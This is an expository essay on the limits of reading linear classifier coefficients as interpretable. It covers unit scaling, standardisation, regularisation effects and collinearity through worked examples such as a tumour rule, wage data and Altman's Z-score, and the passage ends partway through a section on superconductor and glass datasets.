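# Why linear classifier coefficients alone do not make a model interpretable

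## What a linear classifier computes and why its coefficients are trusted

A linear classifier sorts cases into two classes by adding up weighted measurements. Banks use such rules to decide on loan applications, and doctors use them to estimate the risk of a disease. The measurements, such as an applicant's income or the size of a tumour, are the *features*. The classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the feature's *coefficient* or weight, and adds the products to get a *score*. A case whose score exceeds a cut-off, the *threshold*, goes into the positive class ("cancer", say), and all other cases go into the negative class. That sorting is the *decision*. For features x₁ to xₙ, coefficients c₁ to cₙ and a threshold T:

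score = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

decision = positive class if score > T, otherwise negative class

A score used with a threshold in this way is called a *linear discriminant function*. The cases that score exactly T form the boundary between the classes, which is a line with two features and a plane with three. Multiplying all the coefficients and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decisions, so the size of a coefficient matters to the decision only relative to the other coefficients and T.

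Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, give an example small enough to work by hand:

0.3 × size (mm²) + 0.4 × shape + 0.5 × growth (%) > 10 means cancer

Size is the area of a tumour, shape is some measure of its form, and growth is the percentage by which it has grown since the last test. The rule is hypothetical, and Huber and colleagues give no example patients. As an illustration that is not from their paper, suppose that size runs from 0 to 100, shape from 0 to 10 and growth from 0 to 30, and that a patient has the values 30, 5 and 6.

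| Feature | Coefficient | Illustrative range | Patient's value | Coefficient × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (mm²) | 0.3 | 0 to 100 | 30 | 9 |
| Shape | 0.4 | 0 to 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Growth (%) | 0.5 | 0 to 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Score | | | | 14 |

The score of 14 exceeds 10, so the decision is "cancer".

A training procedure chooses the coefficients from past cases whose class is already known. Linear discriminant analysis uses the coefficients Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of the cases in each class and Σ is the matrix of the features' variances and covariances within the classes. This takes the difference between the averages and corrects for how the features vary, separately and together. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(score − T)), and picks the coefficients and the threshold T that make the known classes of the training cases as probable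 as possible. Score minus threshold is then the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of the positive class divided by the probability of the other class. A linear support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest strip around it, subject to a penalty for each training case that lands inside the strip or on the wrong side. Cases well clear of the strip on their own side have no influence on the result. All three methods produce a weighted sum and a threshold, but on the same data their coefficients usually differ, even after rescaling.

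### Who calls the coefficients interpretable

A deep neural network may have millions of coefficients in many layers, and nobody can follow a prediction through them. A linear model has one coefficient per feature. According to *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu et al., 2026), people regard linear models as interpretable mainly because of this apparent one-to-one match between features and coefficients.

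The view that linear models are interpretable is old and widespread. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human understands, and reports that the field recognises three kinds of model as interpretable: decision trees, rules and linear models. Molnar writes in *Linear Regression*, a textbook chapter, "The linearity of the learned relationship makes the interpretation easy." Huber and colleagues collect similar lines, including one by Hall, Phan and Ambati (2017) on the "elegant simplicity" of linear models.

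Recent papers treat the interpretability of linear models as needing no argument, and mostly mention it in passing. *NIMO* (2025) presents a method of the same name that adds a neural network's corrections to a linear model. The method rests on the premise that linear coefficients provide "inherently interpretable feature effects". *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) calls a linear model "directly interpretable through feature importance". *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), which tests whether people accept an algorithm more readily when they can see its logic, describes each feature's contribution as "directly quantifiable". *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) classes linear models as "simple and self-explanatory".

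Regulators have adopted this view. *Annexe 2*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, rates types of algorithm for interpretability. It gives linear regression a high rating "because of linearity and monotonicity", logistic regression a good one and support vector machines a low one. The low rating applies to support vector machines that first map the features into a space of many more dimensions. A linear support vector machine skips that step and computes the same kind of sum as logistic regression. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for bank supervisors, contrasts deep networks with linear regression and its "explainable mathematical relationships". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with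 logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

People also use linear coefficients to explain nonlinear models. LIME, a popular technique for explaining a complex model, fits a small linear model around one prediction and presents that model's coefficients as the explanation. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) describes a related method in which a stronger model teaches local linear models, chosen because linear coefficients "readily lend themselves to statistical interpretation". If coefficients explain less than people suppose, these explanations do too.

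The claim is more conditional than Huber and colleagues make it sound. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, read the weights as the effects of the features, but they add that a regression with hundreds of features and complex interaction terms is "not that interpretable anymore". The ICO attaches a similar condition about the number of features. Hsieh, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI*, place linear models among the most interpretable but list correlated features as a limitation, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that classical models can mislead when their assumptions fail. An accurate model with a handful of separate features would meet these conditions on feature count, correlation and fit, and the tumour rule is meant to look like such a model.

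Most of these statements are about linear regression, where the weighted sum is itself the prediction, such as a price or a temperature. A classifier also applies a threshold to the sum, and often a curve that converts it to a probability. Few of the sources consider whether their claims about the sum also hold for classifiers.

### Five arguments and a reply

Huber and colleagues list five common arguments for considering linear models interpretable: the model has a simple structure, the structure is easy to understand, the output is easy to understand, each weight is the mean change in the prediction when its feature increases by one unit, and features with larger weights affect the result more. They cite *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey by Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, as the source. But in their paragraph on linear regression, Moraffah, Karami and colleagues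 give only the two arguments about weights, and they immediately warn that the effects are hard to interpret when features are on different scales. They suggest using t-statistics and chi-square scores to address this. Huber and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because these statistics add assumptions that are hard to justify for the data at hand.

Simplicity is not enough to make a model interpretable, because a model built on a spurious feature can be as simple as one built on the features that matter, or simpler. The arguments that linear models are easy to understand depend on the meanings of "easy" and "understand", which have no agreed definition. Two facts count against reading weights as effects. The weights change with the units, so a weight of 0.3 on a tumour's size in mm² becomes 30 when the size is given in cm². Correlation between features also makes the weights confusing,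 even when the units agree.

The general complaint here is that "interpretable" has come to mean "easy to compute". Huber and colleagues imagine a diagnosis based on 5 × blood pressure + 3 × body temperature + 7 × body mass index. Any patient with a calculator can work out the result, but neither the patient nor the doctor can say what it measures. They raise the same concern about the tumour rule, asking whether anybody would go into surgery because of it, even if it were 100% accurate on the given data.

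The rhetorical question is the weaker part of this argument. Whether doctors would act on a weighted sum is an empirical matter, and ICO notes medical uses of scoring systems that require users only to add, subtract and multiply a few numbers. Such a sum can also have meaning. If the coefficients come from logistic regression, each product is an amount of log-odds, and these amounts can be added whether they come from a tumour's size or its growth. The distinction between computing the sum and understanding it still holds, because a person can correctly compute 14 without knowing why a square millimetre should count for 0.3, or whether 14 is far above 10 or only just above it.

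### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton had attacked the claim on different grounds seven years earlier. He observed that researchers called models interpretable in their papers without defining the term, and seemed to mean several different things by it. He distinguished three of these meanings.

*Simulatability*, the strictest of the three, requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. *Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee this for a deep network.

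Only the last of these comes with linearity. Simulatability depends on a model's size, so Lipton concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". A linear model with thousands of features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in about seven rules or nodes. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa et al. (2026) score a linear model's interpretability by counting its non-zero coefficients, though they acknowledge that this count is a proxy for something they cannot measure directly.

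Decomposability fails for a different reason, which is that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as neural networks. A coefficient on an obscure combination of measurements has no clear meaning. In work on medical records, Lipton and two co-authors found that linear models could approach the accuracy of a recurrent neural network only with such features.

Rules and decision trees can also be hard to interpret. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two features, x and y, with a boundary at y = x. A decision tree can only cut parallel to the axes, so it approximates the diagonal with a staircase of if-then rules that are about as informative to a human as a neural network's weights. A linear classifier needs only two coefficients, 1 and −1, so it is clearly easier to read in this case.

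The tumour rule easily passes the test of simulatability because it takes only three multiplications, two additions and a comparison. Lipton's argument about size therefore doesn't apply to it, but the complaint of Huber and colleagues fully does. Someone who calls the rule interpretable and someone who denies it may both be right, because they may be using the word in different senses. This is why Lipton asks anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to say which sense they mean.

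### Four questions to put to a coefficient

For coefficients, it helps to go by what the reader wants to know. There are at least four questions:

1. How does the output change if this feature changes?
2. Which feature matters most?
3. What can one learn from the coefficient about how the feature and the class go together in the world?
4. What settled this particular case?

A coefficient measures how much the score changes when one feature changes, which Molnar and colleagues call the feature effect. If growth rises by one percentage point while size and shape stay fixed, the score rises by 0.5, whatever the patient's starting values. But "output" can also mean the decision or the probability, and the coefficient alone doesn't give the change in either. The patient with a score of 14 stays in the class "cancer" whether growth rises to 7% or drops to zero, because even at zero the score is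 9 + 2 = 11, which is still above 10. In logistic regression, the change in probability depends on the patient's current score.

Molnar and colleagues distinguish a feature's effect from its importance, which ranks features by their relevance to the prediction. Over the illustrative ranges, size can add up to 30 points to the score, growth up to 15 and shape up to 4. Many readers take the importance ranking from the coefficients, which would put growth (0.5) first and size (0.3) last.

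How a feature and a class are related is a question about tumours or borrowers, not about the model. Scientists usually care most about this question, and it is the one for which coefficients have the worst record. The statistician Leo Breiman thought that linear regression gives a fairly interpretable picture of how the outcome and features are related. But *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts his complaint that colleagues judged the causal relevance of variables from the coefficients of simple models without checking whether a linear model could have generated the data. A coefficient also depends on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the coefficient that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. *The Truth about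 Linear Regression*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, shows that the best coefficients also change when the distribution of the features in the population changes, unless the true relationship is linear.

Even people who teach linear models can get their coefficients wrong. To show how easy a linear model is to read, Hsieh and colleagues fit house prices to floor area and number of bedrooms, using four houses. They say both coefficients are positive and give $150 per square foot and $25,000 per bedroom as sample values. But all four houses cost exactly $200 per square foot, so least squares, the standard fitting method, gives floor area a coefficient of 200 and bedrooms a coefficient of zero. More bedrooms do go with higher prices in these data, but the coefficient is zero because the number of bedrooms adds no information about price once floor area is known.

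Sharma and colleagues set two conditions for reading coefficients as facts about the world, neither of which the scoring formula guarantees. The coefficients should stay about the same when one refits the model to a new sample from the same source, and their signs and sizes should make physical sense, so that similar features get similar weights.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers and regulators mostly want to know how a model behaves overall, while a customer wants to know about one credit decision. The coefficients alone cannot explain that decision, because they are the same for everybody. But multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's own value gives that feature's contribution to the decision, and Guidotti and colleagues describe explanations that display the sign and size of such contributions. Salih and Wang (2024) therefore go too far in *Are Linear Regression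 Models White Box and Interpretable?* when they hold that linear regression has nothing to offer this customer, on the grounds that a coefficient is an average over all the training cases and cannot show a mortgage applicant which item on the form led to the rejection. For the patient with the tumour, the contributions are 9 for size, 3 for growth and 2 for shape. Size contributes the most despite having the smallest coefficient, although its contribution alone is below the threshold of 10.

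## How units and scaling change the coefficients

Changing the unit of a feature changes its coefficient but none of the decisions. If one divides the first feature by a number k and multiplies its coefficient by k, the product stays the same:

c₁x₁ = (k × c₁) × (x₁ / k)

The tumour rule's coefficient for size therefore changes from 0.3 per mm² to 30 per cm², because k is 100. In the new unit, the patient's tumour measures 0.3 cm² and still adds 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, so the score and the decision don't change. But the coefficient for size goes from the smallest of the three to by far the largest. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) gives an example of the same reversal, in a classifier that uses an object's length and weight. Weight seems to matter more when length is measured in decimetres,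 but length seems to matter more when it is measured in metres.

Some unit conversions also move the zero point. A coefficient of 3 points per degree Celsius becomes 1.67 points per degree Fahrenheit, and one must also either subtract 53.3 from the score or add 53.3 to the threshold.

If training only optimizes the fit to the data, retraining the model in the new unit gives the same coefficients as converting the old ones by hand. Logistic regression, for instance, can reach the same scores, and so the same fit, in either unit. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) gives the example of regressing the logarithm of men's earnings on height. The slope is 0.024 per inch, 0.00096 per millimetre or 1549 per mile, and the t-statistic is the same in all three units.

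Altman's Z-score, a linear discriminant function from 1968, predicts bankruptcy from five financial ratios. A Greek course handout, *Μοντέλο Ζ-score*, lists the original coefficients as 0.012, 0.014, 0.033, 0.006 and 0.999. Moneyterms' *Altman Z-score*, a finance reference page, lists them as 1.2, 1.4, 3.3, 0.6 and 1, because ratios that Altman expressed as percentages are now expressed as fractions. Only the last ratio, sales divided by total assets, keeps its coefficient, apart from rounding. That coefficient is about thirty times the next largest in the original version but ranks fourth of five in the modern one.

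Changing a feature's unit does not change what its coefficient means, as long as the coefficient is reported with its unit. "0.3 points per mm²" and "30 points per cm²" state the same fact, and Huber and colleagues call the two readings contradictory only because they drop the units. Comparing coefficients across features is a problem, however, because comparing 0.3 points per mm² with 0.5 points per percentage point treats a square millimetre and a percentage point as equal steps. The usual fixes all replace "one unit" with a step meant to be comparable across features.

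### One standard deviation as the step

The most common repair multiplies each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature, s:

standardised coefficient = cᵢ × sᵢ

Multiplying a feature's coefficient c by its standard deviation s gives the change in the score when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. This product doesn't depend on the feature's units. For example, converting from mm² to cm² divides s by 100 and multiplies c by 100.

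*Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from the Python library scikit-learn, applies this to data on 534 American workers surveyed in 1985. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the hourly wage. It is a regression model, but it computes a weighted sum just as a linear classifier does. The table gives five of its 19 coefficients. The scaled values use the standard deviations of all 534 workers, whereas the tutorial uses those of the training cases, so the two sets of values differ slightly.

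| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Coefficient × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a union member (yes/no) | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.045 |
| Male (yes/no) | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Education (years) | 0.055 | 2.6 | 0.143 |
| Experience (years) | 0.035 | 12.4 | 0.433 |
| Age (years) | −0.031 | 11.7 | −0.362 |

Ranked by raw coefficient, union membership is first of the 19 variables, experience eighth and age thirteenth. After scaling, experience, age and education rank highest. Scaling clearly changes the ranking, although experience and age also tend to rise together, which makes their coefficients unreliable for a different reason.

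The tutorial also gets the unit of the output wrong. It says that a year of education adds 0.054699 dollars to the hourly wage. But the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so a year of education multiplies the predicted wage by 10^0.0547, an increase of about 13%. Similarly, the predicted wage for non-members of a union is about 24% lower than for members, other things equal, not 12 cents lower. A coefficient's unit depends on the unit of the output as well as that of the feature.

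Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) criticise standardising in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*. One objection is that a standardised coefficient depends on the feature's standard deviation in the sample as well as on the rule. Suppose that a hospital and a screening programme use the same rule, and that growth has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in both, giving it a standardised coefficient of 4. In the hospital, tumour sizes have a standard deviation of 20 mm², so size gets 6 and ranks above growth. The screening programme finds mostly small tumours, with a standard deviation of 5 mm², so size gets 1.5 and ranks below growth.

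In *Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models*, Grace and Bollen (2005) add that standardization treats one standard deviation of one feature as equivalent to one standard deviation of another, which nobody has shown. This assumption is most plausible for normally distributed features, where six standard deviations cover nearly all the values. Income is badly skewed, so one standard deviation below the average can be a negative income. In Grace and Bollen's own data on plants regrowing after wildfires in California, the observed ranges of all four variables were 71% to 78% of six standard deviations, so the distortion was small because it was about the same for each variable.

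Gelman credits Bring (1994) with the further objection that the calculation mixes two kinds of variation. The coefficient refers to a change in one feature with the others fixed, but the standard deviation describes how the feature varies when nothing is fixed. If the other features largely determine a feature, it cannot move by a full standard deviation on its own. Bring therefore multiplies s by √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features predict, and by a factor that is the same for every feature. *Which variables have the biggest effect?*, a course handout based on Bring's paper, proves that in linear regression this ranks the features exactly as their t-statistics do. The t-statistics proposed by Moraffah and colleagues are therefore better justified than Huber and colleagues allow, although these statistics still depend on the sample.

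Dividing a standardised coefficient by its feature's standard deviation recovers the original coefficient. Salih and Wang object that after standardising, users can no longer tell how a change in a feature affects the outcome, but this is true only if the analyst discards the standard deviations. Grace and Bollen recommend publishing the original coefficients together with the values used to scale them.

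### Yes/no features and categories

A standard deviation is an odd step for a feature that is either 0 or 1. When half the cases have a 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, but the feature can only change by 1. Gelman proposes leaving yes/no features unscaled and dividing numeric ones by two standard deviations, roughly the distance from a low value to a high one. Changing a balanced yes/no feature from 0 to 1 is then comparable to changing a scaled numeric feature by one unit.

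Gelman applies his rule to a logistic regression that predicts whether a New York apartment has rodents. Before scaling, the coefficients for apartment defects and Hispanic residents look about equal, at 0.49 and 0.51. After scaling, the coefficient for defects rises to 1.47 and the other is unchanged. The choice of scaling also matters in the wage model. The coefficient for education is 3.2 times the one for union membership if one scales both variables by one standard deviation, 1.2 times if one scales only education, and 2.4 times under Gelman's rule.

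The rule works less well for rare characteristics. If 10% of cases are coded 1, two standard deviations are only 0.6, so the full step from 0 to 1 is larger than the two-standard-deviation step used for a numeric feature. Gelman admits this and claims only that his rule is better than using one standard deviation.

Features with several categories bring in a further choice. The wage model has a separate 0-or-1 column for each of six occupations:

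| Occupation | Coefficient in the tutorial | Relative to management |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.091 | 0 |
| Professional | 0.072 | −0.019 |
| Clerical | 0.000 | −0.090 |
| Other | −0.025 | −0.116 |
| Sales | −0.047 | −0.137 |
| Service | −0.091 | −0.182 |

Every worker has exactly one occupation, so one can add any number to all six occupation coefficients and subtract it from the model's constant without changing any prediction. Many analysts fix the numbers by choosing a *reference category*, whose coefficient is set to zero, and measuring the others against it. With management as the reference, the coefficient for service work is −0.182, which makes it the largest in the model in absolute value, ahead of union membership. Only the differences between categories are meaningful, such as the 0.182 between managers and service workers, which corresponds to a wage about 52% higher for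 managers. The zero for clerical work therefore doesn't mean that clerical work has no effect on wages.

### Ranges and the average case

Instead of the standard deviation, one can multiply the coefficient by the feature's range:

largest possible effect = |cᵢ| × (maximum − minimum)

Multiplying a coefficient by the feature's range gives the most that the feature can move the score. This measure ranked size above growth and shape in the tumour rule. It doesn't require a normal distribution, and it treats yes/no features sensibly because their range is always 1. But the range depends on only two cases, the highest and the lowest. A single mistyped tumour size can double it, and larger samples tend to contain more extreme values. The distance between the first and third quartiles is less sensitive to outliers, but it is zero for union membership because more than three quarters of the workers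 are non-members.

Grace and Bollen suggest that the researcher choose a "relevant range" from knowledge of the subject. Their wildfire model predicts the percentage of ground covered by plants:

cover = 0.038 × elevation (m) + 0.149 × stand age (years) − 7.96 × fire severity (index)

The coefficient for severity is about 209 times that for elevation. Over the ranges Grace and Bollen chose, the effect of elevation (1165 m) is about 44 percentage points and that of severity (7 units) is about 56, a ratio of 1.3. Scaling by standard deviations gives nearly the same ratio. In this case, almost any reasonable scaling gives much the same result and corrects the impression from the raw coefficients that severity matters far more than elevation. Using a range assumes that the relationship is a straight line across it, which is why they kept to elevations they had observed.

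Standard deviations and ranges describe the rule across many cases. For a single case, one can compare each value with the average, x̄:

contribution relative to the average case = cᵢ × (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

These contributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score. Suppose the average patient has a size of 25 mm², a shape of 3 and a growth of 2%, and so scores 9.7. Our patient scores 4.3 points more, of which 1.5 come from size, 0.8 from shape and 2.0 from growth. Growth contributes most to this difference from the average, although size contributed most (9 of 14 points) when the comparison was with zero. Both calculations are right. Comparing with the average also means that the contributions don't depend on where a scale has its zero. A temperature of 37 °C multiplied by a coefficient of 3 gives 111 points, and the same temperature in Fahrenheit, with the coefficient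 converted to match, gives 164, but the difference from the average patient is the same on either scale.

The average can be a poor standard of comparison. In the wage data, 82% of workers are not union members, so no worker matches the average for union membership. With a skewed feature such as income, most people are below average.

Moving a feature's zero point can change the sign of another feature's coefficient if the model multiplies the two together. Gelman fits a model of Americans' party identification that includes income, political ideology and their product. The coefficient of income is −0.43 on the original scales and +0.41 after he centres and rescales the features, although the predictions are identical. The negative coefficient is the effect of income for somebody whose ideology is zero, which is outside the scale of 1 to 7.

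### When training penalises large coefficients

Rescaling a feature changes only how the model is presented, unless the training procedure penalises large coefficients, as many do to keep a model from fitting noise. *Ridge* adds a multiple λ of the sum of the squared coefficients to the error that training minimises. The *lasso* adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values, which pushes some coefficients to exactly zero. A coefficient of 30 per cm² describes the same effect as one of 0.3 per mm² but adds far more to the penalty, so training on cm² shrinks the effect of size more than training on mm² does.

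Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive formulas for linear regression with uncorrelated features. Without noise or scaling, and with n cases and a feature of variance v, they reduce to:

ridge: fitted coefficient = true coefficient × nv / (nv + λ)

lasso: fitted coefficient = true coefficient − λ / (nv), or zero if λ / (nv) is larger than the true coefficient

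The lasso formula is for a positive coefficient. With 100 patients, a λ of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 mm² for size, the variance in mm² is 400, and ridge leaves 99.75% of the coefficient. In cm² the variance is 0.04, and ridge leaves 4/104, or about 4%. Converted back, the coefficient is 0.012 per mm² instead of 0.299, so size has little effect on the model's predictions. The two fits will classify some patients differently.

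Linear support vector machines have the same problem even without an added penalty. They maximize the width of a margin measured in feature space, and changing a feature's unit stretches that space in one direction.

Standardising the features before training removes the dependence on units, but the penalty's effect on a yes/no feature can still depend on the proportion q of ones, through the variance v = q(1 − q). With ridge, standardised features all shrink by the same factor, n / (n + λ). With the lasso, the amount subtracted from the coefficient is λ / (n√v), which is about five times larger when 99% of cases have a 1 than when half do. Dividing the feature by its variance instead of its standard deviation removes this dependence for the lasso but makes the estimates noisier. For the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, Larsson and Wallin show that no scaling of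 this kind works, and they adjust the penalties instead.

In one simulation, 20 of 1000 yes/no features had the same true coefficient of 1. Without scaling, the lasso consistently gave a coefficient of zero to the feature that equalled 1 in 99% of cases. The choice of scaling also matters on real data, though by varying amounts. The lasso was trained once on standardised features and once on features divided by their largest absolute value, and all the coefficients were converted back to the original units. On a chemical dataset called triazines, the five largest coefficients under standardisation were all zero under the other method. On housing data, four of the five stayed nonzero, two of them with little change.

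Bayesian methods face the same choice, because a prior distribution that favours coefficients near zero works like a penalty. In *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) therefore rescale every feature that isn't yes/no to a standard deviation of 0.5 before applying their prior. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) extend the warning about scaling to the small linear models that LIME and similar techniques use as explanations. Anyone who publishes coefficients from a penalised model should also report the scaling, because it affects their values.

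### Adding blood pressure to temperature

Kovalerchuk and his co-authors think that scaling does not solve the deeper problem. Medical data consist of *heterogeneous features*, which measure different kinds of things, such as blood pressure, cholesterol and temperature. They argue that a sum of blood pressure and temperature "is not a part of the medical language", and that if the sum is meaningless, so is the fact that one weight is twice another. They call an explanation in terms foreign to the field a *quasi-explanation*. In their view, coefficients are fairly easy to interpret only for homogeneous features, such as temperature at different times. Huber and colleagues compare the problem to adding three apples and four oranges, which is possible only after introducing the concept of fruit.

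A linear model's coefficients convert every input to the same unit before the model adds them, which weakens the argument that it adds unlike quantities such as blood pressure and temperature. Multiplying a coefficient in points per mm² by a size in mm² gives points. In Grace and Bollen's equation, metres, years and an index of burnt twigs all become percentage points of plant cover, which an ecologist can measure. In logistic regression, the common unit is log-odds. For example, each defect in a New York apartment adds 0.49 to the log-odds of rodents. These are the common units, or "fruit", that Huber and colleagues ask for.

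The reply is weaker for some classifiers than for others. The score in linear discriminant analysis is also in log-odds if the features are normally distributed with the same covariances in both classes. The score of a support vector machine is not in log-odds, and neither are the points of the tumour rule, which were not fitted to data. Even in logistic regression, the products are log-odds of the disease only to the extent that the model fits. A doctor may also find log-odds as unfamiliar as a weighted sum.

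Measuring features in the same unit is not enough to make their coefficients interpretable. Education, experience and age in the wage model are all in years, yet education has the largest raw coefficient of the three and the smallest standardised one. A shared unit doesn't make raw coefficients comparable if one feature varies over a few years and another over several decades. Kovalerchuk and colleagues themselves doubt that a weighted sum of systolic and diastolic blood pressure means much, although both are pressures in the same arteries at different moments of the heartbeat.

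Their own remedy shows that heterogeneous features can be compared. They turn the linear boundary into a staircase of rules, each with limits in the original units, and then measure how sensitive the decision is to each feature. For a step 10 m long and 50 kg high, the result depends on the smallest differences that an expert considers meaningful. If these are 2 m and 5 kg, the step covers 5 units of length and 10 of weight. If they are 2 m and 25 kg, it covers 5 and 2, and the order of importance reverses. The rules need the same expert judgement as the coefficients, and one can apply that judgement directly to the coefficients by multiplying each by the smallest meaningful difference in its feature.

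Comparing two coefficients requires stating how large a change in each feature is being considered, and that choice has to come from knowledge of the subject or the population. Ratios of coefficients are useful here if they keep their units. In the tumour rule, 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67, so one percentage point of growth changes the score as much as 1.67 mm² of size. This comparison holds even if the score has no meaning of its own, so it also applies to a support vector machine, and an oncologist can judge whether it is plausible.

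## How correlated inputs distort weights and signs

A coefficient describes how a model's output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. When features are correlated, few real cases change this way, and sometimes none can. In the wage model, age has a coefficient of −0.031, although older workers in the data tend to earn more. According to scikit-learn, a plot of wage against age compares workers who also differ in other ways, whereas the coefficient compares workers of different ages with the same education, experience and other features.

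Such workers hardly exist. For all five workers whose records the tutorial prints, experience equals age minus years of education minus six, and the averages for all 534 fit the same formula to within 0.01 years. Somebody evidently calculated experience from the other two features. So nobody can gain a year of education while age and experience stay fixed, which is the change that the coefficient for education (13% more pay) describes. The changes that can happen involve two features at once:

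| Change | Coefficients | Predicted wage |
|---|---|---|
| A year older, with a year more experience | 0.035 − 0.031 | +1% |
| A year of school in place of a year of work, at the same age | 0.055 − 0.035 | +5% |
| A year more school and a year older, with the same experience | 0.055 − 0.031 | +6% |

The data determine these combinations much better than the three separate coefficients. If you add any number to the coefficients for education and experience, subtract it from the one for age and adjust the constant, the predictions hardly change. This is because the three features have a strong linear dependence, which statisticians call *collinearity*. When scikit-learn refitted the model 25 times, each time on four fifths of the data, some fits gave experience a positive coefficient and age a negative one, and others did the reverse. Dropping age made the coefficient for experience much steadier.

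Most research on collinearity is about regression, but it carries over to classifiers. Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, shows that fitting class labels coded as +1 and −1 by least squares gives coefficients proportional to those of linear discriminant analysis, whatever the sizes of the classes. Only the threshold can differ, and only if the classes differ in size. Ridge regression corresponds to a regularised discriminant analysis in the same way. Logistic regression and support vector machines have no such exact equivalence. But moving weight from one feature to a near-copy of it hardly changes any score, so the data also do little to determine how these methods split weight between the two.

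### Two measurements of one tumour

Suppose a clinic records the length and width of each tumour. Length has a correlation of 0.50 with the label (cancer or not), width has one of 0.45, and the two have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. With all three variables standardised, least squares gives:

length: (0.50 − 0.95 × 0.45) / (1 − 0.95²) = 0.74

width: (0.45 − 0.95 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.95²) = −0.26

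Width has a negative coefficient even though wider tumours are more often cancerous. The sign is correct because, among tumours of the same length, the wider ones are less often cancerous in these data. The coefficient therefore reflects shape and does not mean that wide tumours are safer overall.

A small change in a feature's correlation with the label can also flip the sign of its coefficient. Width gets a negative coefficient whenever its correlation with the label is below 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. If that correlation were 0.48 instead of 0.45, the coefficients would be 0.45 and 0.05, both positive.

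An analyst can deliberately reverse a coefficient's sign by adding a variable to the model. Hu and Yang (2026), in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, treat each variable as an arrow whose direction depends on its values in the sample. In the simplest case, where all the arrows lie in one plane, a feature's coefficient changes sign if an added feature's arrow falls between the original feature's arrow and the outcome's. They prove that for any regression, and any choice of coefficients to reverse, there are extra variables that reverse only those signs. An analyst who searches enough candidate variables is likely to find one.

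Signs can also change without any manipulation. Hu and Yang cite a study of 67 possible causes of economic growth, based on nearly 89 million regressions. Half of the 18 top-ranked variables changed sign in more than 2% of the draws.

### The variance inflation factor

Collinearity also makes coefficients vary from sample to sample. The coefficient for width equals the slope one gets by regressing the label on the part of width that length cannot predict. In a regression with one feature, the variance of the slope is the noise variance divided by the number of cases n and by the variance of the feature. The unpredictable part of a standardised feature has variance 1 − R², where R² is again the share that the other features predict. Therefore:

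variance of coefficient = (noise variance / n) × 1 / (1 − R²)

The last factor is the *variance inflation factor*. It is 1 when the other features cannot predict a feature at all, and it grows without limit as R² approaches 1. For the tumours, R² is 0.95² = 0.9025 and the factor is 10.3, so the clinic needs about ten times as many cases to estimate the coefficients as precisely as with uncorrelated features.

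With 100 tumours, the coefficient for width is −0.26 with a standard error of 0.28. About one in six samples of this size would give it a positive sign. The clinic would need roughly 460 tumours for the estimate to be two standard errors below zero.

Textbooks derive this formula by assuming that the true relationship is linear and that the errors are unrelated to the features. Sharma and colleagues drop those assumptions and find a second source of variance, so the formula gives only a minimum for how much the coefficients vary.

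### Superconductors and glass

Sharma and colleagues tested their two conditions, stability across samples and physical sense, on two datasets. In the first, the model predicts the temperature below which each of 21,263 superconductors loses its electrical resistance. The 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten statistics (mean, geometric mean, range and so on) for each of eight properties of those elements, such as atomic mass. In the second, the model predicts how far each of 40,000 particles moves in a simulated glass-forming liquid. The 60 features are six local quantities, such as density, each averaged over ten different distances. In both datasets, many features are nearly the same quantity computed in different ways.

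The study fitted ordinary least squares to 500 random resamplings of each dataset. With ten cases per feature, a common sample size in practice, the coefficients often had standard deviations at least as large as their averages, so they failed the stability test.

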